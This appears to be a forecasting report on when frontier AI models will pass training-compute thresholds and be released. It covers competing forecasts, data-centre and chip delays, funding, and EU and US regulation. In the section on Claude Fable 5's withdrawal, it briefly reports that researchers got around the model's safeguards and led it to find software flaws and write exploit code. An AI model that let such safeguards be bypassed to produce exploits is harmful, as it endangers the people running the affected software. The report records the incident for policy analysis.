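Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast starts from investment in the largest training run instead of total compute. It predicts about 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. Its figure for 2028 is well above Kumar and Manning's median of 47 and close to the top of their range. One reason is probably that Kumar and Manning assume training's share of total compute falls from 40% to 30% in 2027, which cuts the growth of training compute that year from 4.1 times to about 3.1.

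The forecasts also differ on when the first model above 10²⁸ FLOP will appear. The simple formula with growth of 5 times a year gives May 2027. Kumar and Manning's 90% interval includes no such model before 2028, while Epoch AI projects the first one in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on investment and the number of developers. The formula's estimate seems overconfident, because it comes from extending one trend without accounting for whether the total supply of computing power can support that growth.

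### Checking the count against known models

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and their 90% intervals contained every observed count. They call this considerable evidence for their forecast. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. The test therefore shows that the method can reproduce past counts, which is easier than predicting future ones.

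The first real test of the paper's forecast is the end of 2025, when it predicted there would be 3 to 11 models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper cites an Epoch AI count of two in April 2025. Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 came out after that, which would make four, near the bottom of the range. However, Epoch AI calls its figure of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Opus 4 speculative and says the true value could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵, which would leave three.

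GPT-4.5 is also hard to classify. Epoch AI's list of large models puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) later guessed that it cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, at about $500 million, which would suggest well over 10²⁶ FLOP. With so few models above the threshold, one doubtful estimate changes the count by a quarter or a third.

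The lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP gives a better test because more models exceed it. Kumar and Manning predicted that 32 to 64 models would do so by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had already identified 33 by about the middle of that year. Kumar and Manning's prediction of 12 to 38 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026 can't be scored the same way, because developers have published too little about that year's models.

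Both forecasts probably undercount models because they rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out secret models and many smaller ones. These omissions matter more as a threshold falls behind the frontier. By 2028, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could be too ordinary to enter the database.

### GPT-5 and the wrong assumption about names

OpenAI used to train each whole-number version of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the last. A forecaster in 2023 could have combined that pattern with compute growth of 5 times a year to predict release dates for GPT-5 and GPT-6. The table compares these calculated dates with a forecast that Epoch AI actually made.

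| Forecast or rule | Date implied | Actual release | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model above 10²⁶ FLOP, growth of 4 times a year | By the end of 2024 | 17 February 2025 | 48 days too early |
| GPT-5 at 100 times GPT-4, growth of 5 times | 22 January 2026 | 7 August 2025 | 168 days too late |
| GPT-6 at 10,000 times GPT-4, growth of 5 times | 3 December 2028 | 3 September 2026 | 822 days too late |

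Epoch AI's forecast did well. Grok 3, the model that passed 10²⁶ FLOP, missed Musk's own deadline by the same 48 days. The crowd forecast on Tamay's question about GPT-4 was also fairly close, at 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP compared with the later estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that gap equals about 109 days of growth.

The rule for GPT-5 and GPT-6 failed because OpenAI stopped following the pattern. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue the pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor. GPT-6 Astra almost certainly used far less than 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, since Colossus 2 would need more than five years to do that much computation at 40% of peak speed.

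Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's reduced pretraining to a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training much more effective, so a developer could cut pretraining by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training match the performance that once took $200 million of pretraining. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a larger model, but that would have taken more data, experiments and time while its rivals were gaining customers.

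The leading model may not be the one trained with the most compute, which is a serious objection to using compute to predict its release date. Epoch AI found in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, even though the compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold each year. According to Transformer, Grok 4 was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP could therefore appear in 2029 without becoming the leading model.

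Epoch AI replies that the savings happen only once. Post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months and could then grow only as fast as the total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. That seems plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure needed to check it.

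### Better algorithms

Improved algorithms let a developer reach a given level of ability with less compute. A model with abilities similar to those expected from a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run could therefore appear before any run passes that threshold.

If training compute grows fivefold each year and algorithms don't improve, a model as capable as one trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP using the algorithms of July 2025 would arrive in March 2029. If algorithms also make compute three times as productive each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the date moves to September 2027. Epoch AI's 90% interval for algorithmic progress is 2 to 6 times a year, which gives February 2028 at the low end and April 2027 at the high end. The calculation assumes that better algorithms work equally well at every model size, which nobody can test before training the larger models.

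Better algorithms could also delay the date when a training run reaches the compute threshold. If experiments on smaller models produce larger gains than one huge training run, developers have a reason to use their chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller than an earlier model's.

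### The missing estimates for 2026

No comparable estimate of training compute seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* list from early December 2026 includes new research on chips, data centres and OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending, but no such estimate.

When a company doesn't disclose its chips or the length of a training run, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from benchmark scores. These estimates differ from the true value by a factor of 2.2 on average, equal to about six months of growth if training compute increases fivefold a year. Errors can reach a factor of 5, or a full year of growth. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, because the extra compute they use while answering also raises their scores.

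Even with full disclosure, it can be unclear what to count in a model's compute total. For example, a developer can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. It is an open question whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used for the larger one, and the answer could determine whether the smaller model passes a threshold.

If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest model released by 1 December 2026 would have used about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Colossus 2 has enough chips for that. It could do about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 120 days at 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, if SpaceX used the whole site for one run. But if nobody has released a model trained with more compute than Grok 4, growth since GPT-4 has averaged only 2.3 times a year. If fivefold growth resumed from Grok 4's level on 1 December 2026, the first model trained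 with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would arrive in August 2030 instead of March 2029.

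## Data centres, chips and money: how delays and shortfalls move the date

A forecast based on computing power assumes that developers will keep getting more chips, along with the buildings and electricity to run them. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated that, if trends held, the largest training run in November 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. By late 2026 the largest known site, Colossus 2, had 1.475 million, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Hyperion should pass 2.5 million when it opens in January 2028, about two months behind the trend. Several other large sites have already fallen more than two months behind schedule.

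### Four large sites

Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, the data-centre programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The builder, Crusoe, began constructing the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced in September 2025 that both were running. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says this was faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which relies on satellite images, permits and company statements, agrees with the September 2025 date for Building 1 but puts Building 2 three months later.

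The later buildings took longer than planned. Building 4 was due to be ready by 24 March 2026, according to a regulatory filing, but Epoch AI estimates that it opened around 23 May. On 10 September, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that Epoch had moved its estimate for those two from July to November. It chose November because, in March, Building 8 looked about seven months from opening, based on how fast Building 3 was expected to progress. Building 3 then took about eight months from the same stage. At that pace, Building 8 would open on 18 November.

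SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis grew faster, but more slowly than some analysts expected. In autumn 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that the site had 200 megawatts (MW) running and enough power secured for more than a gigawatt (GW) that quarter, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site at 239 MW that October and 946 MW in mid-June 2026. But Epoch AI thinks SpaceX finished the June expansion on the schedule given in its stock-market filing.

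Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that Meta would open Prometheus, a 1 GW site in Ohio, in 2026. Economy Middle East's *Meta unveils multi-billion-dollar plans for Prometheus AI data center* also reports that Meta aims to reach 2 GW at Hyperion, in Louisiana, by 2030. Whether Prometheus is late depends on what Meta meant by a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* projects that the site will have 1,022 MW for computing equipment alone in July 2028. If the gigawatt includes cooling and other overheads, which add about 20% at the largest companies' sites, Prometheus should reach it in July 2027. Meta may also count several buildings there that Epoch AI leaves out because it believes Meta doesn't use them for AI.

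| Site and milestone | Expected date | Actual date or latest estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Building 4 | By 24 March 2026 (regulatory filing) | 23 May 2026 | At least 60 days late |
| Abilene, Buildings 7 and 8 | July 2026 (Epoch AI's earlier estimate) | November 2026, unconfirmed | About four months late |
| Colossus 2, about 1 GW | End of 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | June 2026 | More than five months late |
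| Prometheus, 1 GW | End of 2026 (Meta) | July 2027 or July 2028 | 6 or 18 months late |
| Hyperion, about 2 GW | 2030 (Meta) | January 2028 | About two years early |

Hyperion's apparent lead is the least certain entry because nothing was running there in September 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* takes the January 2028 date from a Meta blog post. OpenAI's second Texas site could pass 2.5 million H100-equivalents before Hyperion does. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects 3.6 million there, but the site had no power in July 2026.

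Five milestones are too few to establish a base rate, and only the Abilene filing and Meta's statements give dates from the builders themselves. Epoch AI's records covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to its *Elliot Stewart* page.

### How many data centres are late

In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due that year would be late. The estimate covered 140 projects worldwide, totalling at least 16 GW, of which only 5 GW was under construction, according to Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed*. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) adds that up to 11 GW showed no sign of construction, although a site typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that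 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late and another 10% had quietly changed their dates.

By the spring, headlines had turned this into a claim that half of American data centres were delayed or cancelled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. Writing for SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing dataset, they argue that Sightline counted speculative projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over six months, their own forecast of year-end capacity changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for rented sites.

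Both sides could be right, because they measure lateness differently. A project can miss its developer's announced date without surprising an analyst who expected a delay. SemiAnalysis describes one site, built for the cloud company Nebius in New Jersey, that had a target of 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had only about 25 MW running in mid-December. A forecaster who starts from company announcements therefore needs a larger correction than one who starts from SemiAnalysis's or Epoch AI's estimates.

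Speculative projects can't explain all the delays, though. The Financial Times and the satellite-imaging firm SynMax found that almost 40% of projects due in 2026 were likely to be late, often by more than three months. InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) reports that these projects included sites for Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI, and that builders on OpenAI's projects were short of electricians and pipe fitters.

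Goldman Sachs estimates that 72% of scheduled data centre capacity has historically opened on time, but that only about half of the AI capacity due by 2028 will (cited in Goldman, 2026, *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*). JPMorgan found that developers hadn't started building about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027. Construction typically takes 18 to 24 months, so most of that capacity would open in 2028 at the earliest.

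Many of the data centres announced for later years may never open. Rystad Energy expects developers to add 72 GW in the United States in 2027 and 2028, compared with 109 GW planned, and 49 GW in 2029 and 2030, compared with 191 GW planned (*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline*, 2026). By that estimate, a forecast for 2029 that assumed all the planned capacity would be built would overstate new capacity almost fourfold.

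Data centre construction is still expanding quickly. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* counts 58 GW under construction in the US, nearly as much as the 65 GW already operating. Construction starts fell by 28% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 8.4 GW, then recovered in October. Buildings started in the third quarter would mostly open in 2028, so even a lasting slowdown would have little effect on models trained in 2027.

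### Chips and memory

A late chip can delay a data centre that is otherwise ready. Nvidia announced its Blackwell chips in March 2024, but a design flaw reduced the number of usable chips, and large shipments began only around the end of that year. Core Scientific, which was preparing buildings for the cloud company CoreWeave, later had to redesign some of its infrastructure because Nvidia changed its GB200 system, which uses Blackwell chips. Knuhtsen and colleagues list the redesign, permits and bad weather among the causes of delay at Core Scientific's Texas site.

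Nvidia announced in March 2025 that Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, would ship in the second half of 2026, and it began shipping that August. The same roadmap scheduled Rubin Ultra for the second half of 2027 and a new generation called Feynman for 2028. Developers can't train on a large cluster of new chips until well after the first ones ship. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering Blackwell systems in June 2025, and Building 1 was fully running about three months later. Epoch AI's records for Abilene, Colossus 2 and Prometheus still list only Blackwell chips.

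The projections for 2028 rely heavily on newer chips. Abilene has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, while Epoch AI projects about 2,540 at Hyperion. A delay of one chip generation could leave Hyperion with chips no more efficient than Abilene's. The site would then hold about 2.0 million H100-equivalents instead of 4.1 million, even if Meta finished every building on schedule.

Chip supply also depends on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's. A long interruption there could delay most developers at once.

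Memory is a more immediate constraint. Memory costs have risen roughly fivefold since early 2025, according to an analyst at Omdia quoted in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed*. The analyst says AI data centres are taking supply away from consumer products. This suggests that the shortage affects AI developers more through higher prices than through missing parts. If memory made up 10% of a site's cost before its price rose fivefold, the site would now cost 40% more, and a fixed budget would buy only 71% as much computing power. For a developer whose computing power was growing fivefold a year, that would mean a delay of about two and a half months.

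### Getting power to the buildings

Twelve of the tent-like halls at Meta's Prometheus site looked complete in August 2026, but none had power. Six were waiting for a gas plant due late in the year. Epoch AI expects the other six to wait until July 2028, when another plant should be ready. At Meta's Hyperion site, by contrast, new power stations were due by December 2026, 13 months before the data centre.

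A Stargate site in New Mexico shows how such delays accumulate. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, Oracle first applied to run it on gas turbines, but their emissions came too close to a legal limit. Oracle switched to fuel cells in April 2026, but these also needed gas from a pipeline that had not been built. The state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May the federal energy regulator opened a full review. In June Oracle still told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis now expects first power in 2029, while Epoch AI projects completion in 2028.

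Many developers can't currently connect data centres to the Texas grid. On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections. The grid operator, ERCOT, responded by pausing approvals to switch on data centres of 75 MW or more. On 21 September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that permits resumed in mid-November, but it had found no sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause.

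On 3 December ERCOT still planned to finish the audit by 10 December and present it to the state's utility commission a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Even if the commission then ends the pause, another may follow, because Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on new data centres when she takes office in January.

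The research firm BNEF estimated in August that a Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centre load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Rystad Energy expects a new moratorium lasting until September 2027 to delay only about 3 GW. BNEF's figure probably includes many projects that Rystad doesn't expect anyone to build. In August, the queue at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, held more than 474 GW of requests, over five times the grid's record demand.

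Rystad Energy estimates that if the Texas pauses lasted another year, the United States would have 170 GW of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a reduction of 4%. If every developer lost 4% of its computing power, a release date forecast from computing power would be only nine days later, assuming fivefold growth each year. OpenAI's delay could be much longer, because its Abilene and Shackelford sites are both in Texas.

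### Whether the money will last

Developers and their suppliers are spending enormous sums, but published totals mix money already spent with plans that a company can still drop.

| Amount | What it covers | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| $31.2 billion | Abilene's eight buildings and their chips | Epoch AI's estimate for hardware mostly in place |
| About $40 billion | SpaceX's server lease, reported in October 2026 | Signed contract |
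| More than $50 billion | Hyperion | Meta's announced commitment |
| More than $400 billion over three years | Stargate and related sites, as of September 2025 | Companies' plan |
| $750 billion | All AI infrastructure investment in 2026 | JPMorgan's estimate |

The figure for Hyperion comes from Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, which also gives an eventual size of 5 GW. Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will become that large.

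Stargate's plan is the least settled. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) reported 7 GW of planned capacity, toward a target of 10 GW and $500 billion. By April 2026, only 0.3 GW was running. In *OpenAI Stargate*, Stewart and Cottier (2026) thought the project still had time to finish by 2029, but expected financing and equipment to be difficult at that scale.

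In March 2026 OpenAI cancelled plans for more buildings at Abilene. Crusoe found another customer in Microsoft and began a 450 MW building there for it in October. The cancellation left OpenAI with less future computing power, but the industry as a whole lost little. Companies also rent from direct competitors, as Anthropic has done at Colossus 2 since June 2026. A funding problem at one company therefore weakens a forecast of that company's next model much more than a forecast of the frontier in general.

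A 120-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 24 million H100-equivalents, which would strain even the largest budgets. At Abilene's cost per unit of computing power, a site that size would cost about $735 billion, almost as much as JPMorgan's figure for all AI infrastructure investment in 2026. At Hyperion's lower projected cost, it would cost about $360 billion, or about $160 billion if the run used fewer chips and took nine months. The owner could use the site for other work afterwards, but would have to raise the money before knowing how good the model was.

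### How far the date moves

The simple trend, in which training compute grows fivefold every year from Grok 4 onwards, puts the first model trained with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP on 30 March 2029. If all new capacity arrives six months late, the date moves to 30 September. The delay is the same whatever the growth rate. If compute grew threefold a year, the date would move from December 2030 to June 2031.

In practice only some of the capacity is late. Suppose a developer's computing power would grow 5 times a year if all of it arrived on time. If half arrives six months late, the developer has about 72% of the computing power it would otherwise have had at any moment, and reaches each level about 73 days late.

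Even this overstates the correction a forecaster should make, because the past trend comes from data centres that opened and so already includes the usual delays. The date should move only if delays get worse. If the share of late capacity rises from 28% to 50%, as Goldman Sachs's figures suggest, and late capacity is always six months late, the date moves by only 35 days, to early May 2029.

Halving the available computing power causes a longer delay. It pushes back every target by the time developers need to double their computing power, which is about five months if that power grows fivefold a year and nearly eight if it grows threefold. Halving the estimate for Grok 4 has the same effect.

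A lasting fall in growth, however, means the developer never catches up. If growth falls from 5 times a year to 3, the remaining wait becomes 1.46 times as long (ln 5 ÷ ln 3). The table applies each change to two targets and assumes that the fall in growth begins on 1 December 2026.

| Change | 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None, growth of 5 times a year | May 2027 | March 2029 |
| All new capacity six months late | November 2027 | September 2029 |
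| Half the computing power | October 2027 | September 2029 |
| Growth falls to 3 times a year | August 2027 | April 2030 |
| Half the computing power and growth of 3 times a year | March 2028 | December 2030 |

A six-month construction delay pushes back the nearer target more than the fall in growth does. The fall in growth pushes back the further target by 13 months, more than twice as much as the construction delay. The two delay a target equally if it is about 13 months away on the original trend.

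Even if growth in the computing power used for training slowed to 3 times a year, developers would still have to double their spending on training annually, assuming each dollar keeps buying 1.49 times as much computing power every year. If they held spending constant from December 2026 and relied only on better chips, the date would move to 2036. Whether investors keep paying for larger runs therefore matters more to forecasters than a single late data centre.

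### Releases that need no new data centre

Developers can train many of the models they will release in 2027 on chips they already have. The Abilene data centre, running at 40% of its peak speed, could perform about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days, about 17 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A construction delay would hardly affect a model of that size, but OpenAI would have to devote the whole site to training it.

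Smaller training runs, such as GPT-5's, depend even less on new sites. The forecast that some company will release a new leading model in 2027 therefore barely changes if Hyperion or Shackelford opens late. A forecast for GPT-7 doesn't have to change much either, since OpenAI could give that name to a model of any size.

A developer with too few chips to serve all its customers might delay a model's general release even after training has finished, or it might charge more or limit use. Smaller models usually need fewer chips for each answer, so a shortage gives developers another reason to release one first.

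## Government rules and orders that delay or block releases

Governments can hold up a model's release even after the developer has secured enough chips, finished training and completed its own safety checks. Until 2026 this happened mainly in Europe, where data protection law delayed some models for months and blocked others entirely. In June 2026, the US government forced a leading model offline three days after its release.

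### Late releases in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, compares the release dates of 375 language models in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released the models from June 2018 to May 2026. Relative to the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

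GovAI then looked for the causes of 68 delays and non-releases. This total probably includes a model twice if the company held it back in both places, because 68 is close to 11% plus 7% of 375. GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 (82%) mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and its treatment of personal data used in training. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have met more obstacles than text models. Nine other cases had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

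These causes are less certain than the delays. GovAI worked from public sources, calls its attributions tentative and has not put the study through formal peer review. Companies don't always explain a delay, and when they do, blaming a regulator is less embarrassing than admitting that a product isn't ready. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) notes that technology companies increasingly cite EU rules as the main reason for late products. If a quarter of the 56 cases attributed to regulation had another main cause, regulation's share would fall from 82% to 62%.

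Comparing the EU with the UK gives some support to GovAI's explanation. Both have broadly similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models. However, British users speak English, so missing language support would delay fewer releases in the UK.

None of these delays changes the date of a model's first release. For example, the Claude 3 Opus web app reached the EU 71 days after the US, the only EU delay GovAI found for a model that was leading the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecast that the model would reach the public by the end of March 2024 was still correct, because Americans could use it by then. A forecast about the EU could also have been correct, because European developers got API access on the same day as Americans. GPT-4 Turbo had overtaken Claude 3 Opus by the time the European web app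 opened.

A forecast for the EU should be lower than one for the US. If a model has an 80% chance of release in the US by some date and an 11% chance of being late or absent in Europe, its chance of reaching the EU by the same date is at least 71%. The true chance is higher because some late models still arrive before the deadline. It is probably higher still for new models, because GovAI found that delays had become less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any public model in the EU or UK.

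GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be the greater barrier to European access. Its main example is Claude Fable 5.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday, the company received an order from the US Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

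Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality that quickly, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every older model the company tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

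On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Lawfare, these letters take effect immediately and need no public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

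Applying the letter to an AI model that people use over the internet was much more doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The other is a statutory provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

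Neither provision establishes that using a model counts as exporting it. Under the department's rules, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner in the United States. But Fable 5 users receive only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

The department could argue that a model's answers can reveal the technology, because a foreign developer can collect huge numbers of them and train a rival model to imitate them. According to the essay, this argument would probably not be enough, because programmers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from compiled code, and the rules still exclude compiled code from this kind of export. One company sued over the order on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the most urgent reason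 for a court to decide the matter.

The doubtful legal basis is more likely to shorten such a block than to prevent one, because a letter can stop a release within hours, while a court normally needs weeks or months to overturn it. Political opposition could also shorten a block. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked the department to explain its evidence and its criteria for restoring access, and to say whether other developers should expect similar letters (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

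The order did not change Fable 5's release date because the model had already been released. A forecast of a general release by 30 June came true on 9 June, but a forecast that the public could use the model on 30 June was wrong. If the order had arrived just before the launch and taken as long to resolve, it would have delayed the release by about 19 days.

A developer that can verify nationality might respond to the next such order by keeping its model available only to Americans. Forecasters would then disagree about whether this was a general release, unless the question specified which country's public must have access.

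### From a 90-day draft to a voluntary 30 days

The Trump administration had been considering since the spring whether to review new models before release. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* describes reports from early May 2026 of a plan to require government clearance for certain frontier models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

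The draft order that followed was weaker because it would have let developers choose whether to give the government access to a model up to 90 days before release. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May because of concerns that the order could make American companies less competitive. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, found it almost identical to the draft, except that it shortened the period to 30 days.

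CGTN (2026) calls the 30 days a compromise, and companies had reportedly wanted 14, but the evidence for that request is weak. TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the earlier version allowed companies to share models 14 to 90 days before release, so 14 days may have been the low end of the government's own range rather than the companies' proposal.

The White House's signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, confirms that the review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. It also states that it must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence. The 30 days come before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. CGTN and others incorrectly reported that they come immediately before public release.

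This difference can add weeks to a forecast. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March 2028, gives the government the full 30 days and then gives selected partners access for 40 to 69 days, about as long as the public waited for a model like Claude Mythos Preview. General release would fall between 10 May and 8 June 2028. A forecaster who assumed that general release would immediately follow the government's review would predict 31 March. The order sets no limit on the partners' head start, though many developers would give partners a head start even without the order.

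If a developer already allows 20 business days (28 calendar days) for outside testing, a 30-day government review that runs at the same time would delay the release by only two days.

Outsiders will find it hard to know which models the order covers. It applies only to models with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones qualify, using a classified test. A developer can ask for a decision while its model is in development, but neither the developer nor the government has to publish it.

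The government's influence over releases already goes further than the order. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce took Fable 5 off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. TechSpot reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reports that the government requested the limited rollout. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in July, so the limited rollout lasted between 5 and 35 days.

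OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Fable 5. Most American developers will therefore probably cooperate with a voluntary review, at least while officials seem willing to use export controls. Cooperation doesn't guarantee that a model stays available. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, and the Commerce Department still ordered the restrictions.

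### What could bind developers from 2027 to 2029

Most of the rules due by 2029 require developers to publish information or submit to checks, and only a few let a government keep a finished model from the public.

| Rule | Status | What it requires | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | In force | A lawful basis for using personal data | Yes, in the EU |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documentation and, for the most capable models, risk management | Yes, in the EU |
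| US export controls | In force | A licence, if Commerce demands one | Yes, and in practice worldwide |
| US order of June 2026 | In force, voluntary | Up to 30 days of government access | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No, but breaches bring penalties |
| Illinois audits | From 2028 | Independent checks | Not by themselves |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Disclosure, incident reports and outside review | Not as drafted |
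| Ban on superintelligence | Proposal | An end to some development | Yes, depending on the definition |

The EU has the clearest legal power to remove a model, but developers don't need its approval before a release. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any models, but its data ended in May 2026, three months before enforcement began. Even if the Commission used its Article 93 power often, this would mostly affect European users, because an American company could still release the model at home.

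New York's law and California's similar one rely mainly on publicity and penalties. A developer that hasn't finished its safety documents might delay a release by a few days to avoid breaking the law. The Illinois audits could cause a longer delay if an auditor found a serious breach and the developer chose to correct it before its next release. But a developer that meets the requirements doesn't need a state official's permission to release its model.

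Congress may replace these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to do the following:

- publish a plan for managing the most severe risks;
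- disclose before each release which risks they had assessed, the results and what they had done in response;
- hire licensed independent auditors every six months.

The maximum fine would be $1 million per violation per day. One violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million, or 6% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold. The largest developers earn many times the threshold and could treat the fine as a cost of releasing on time.

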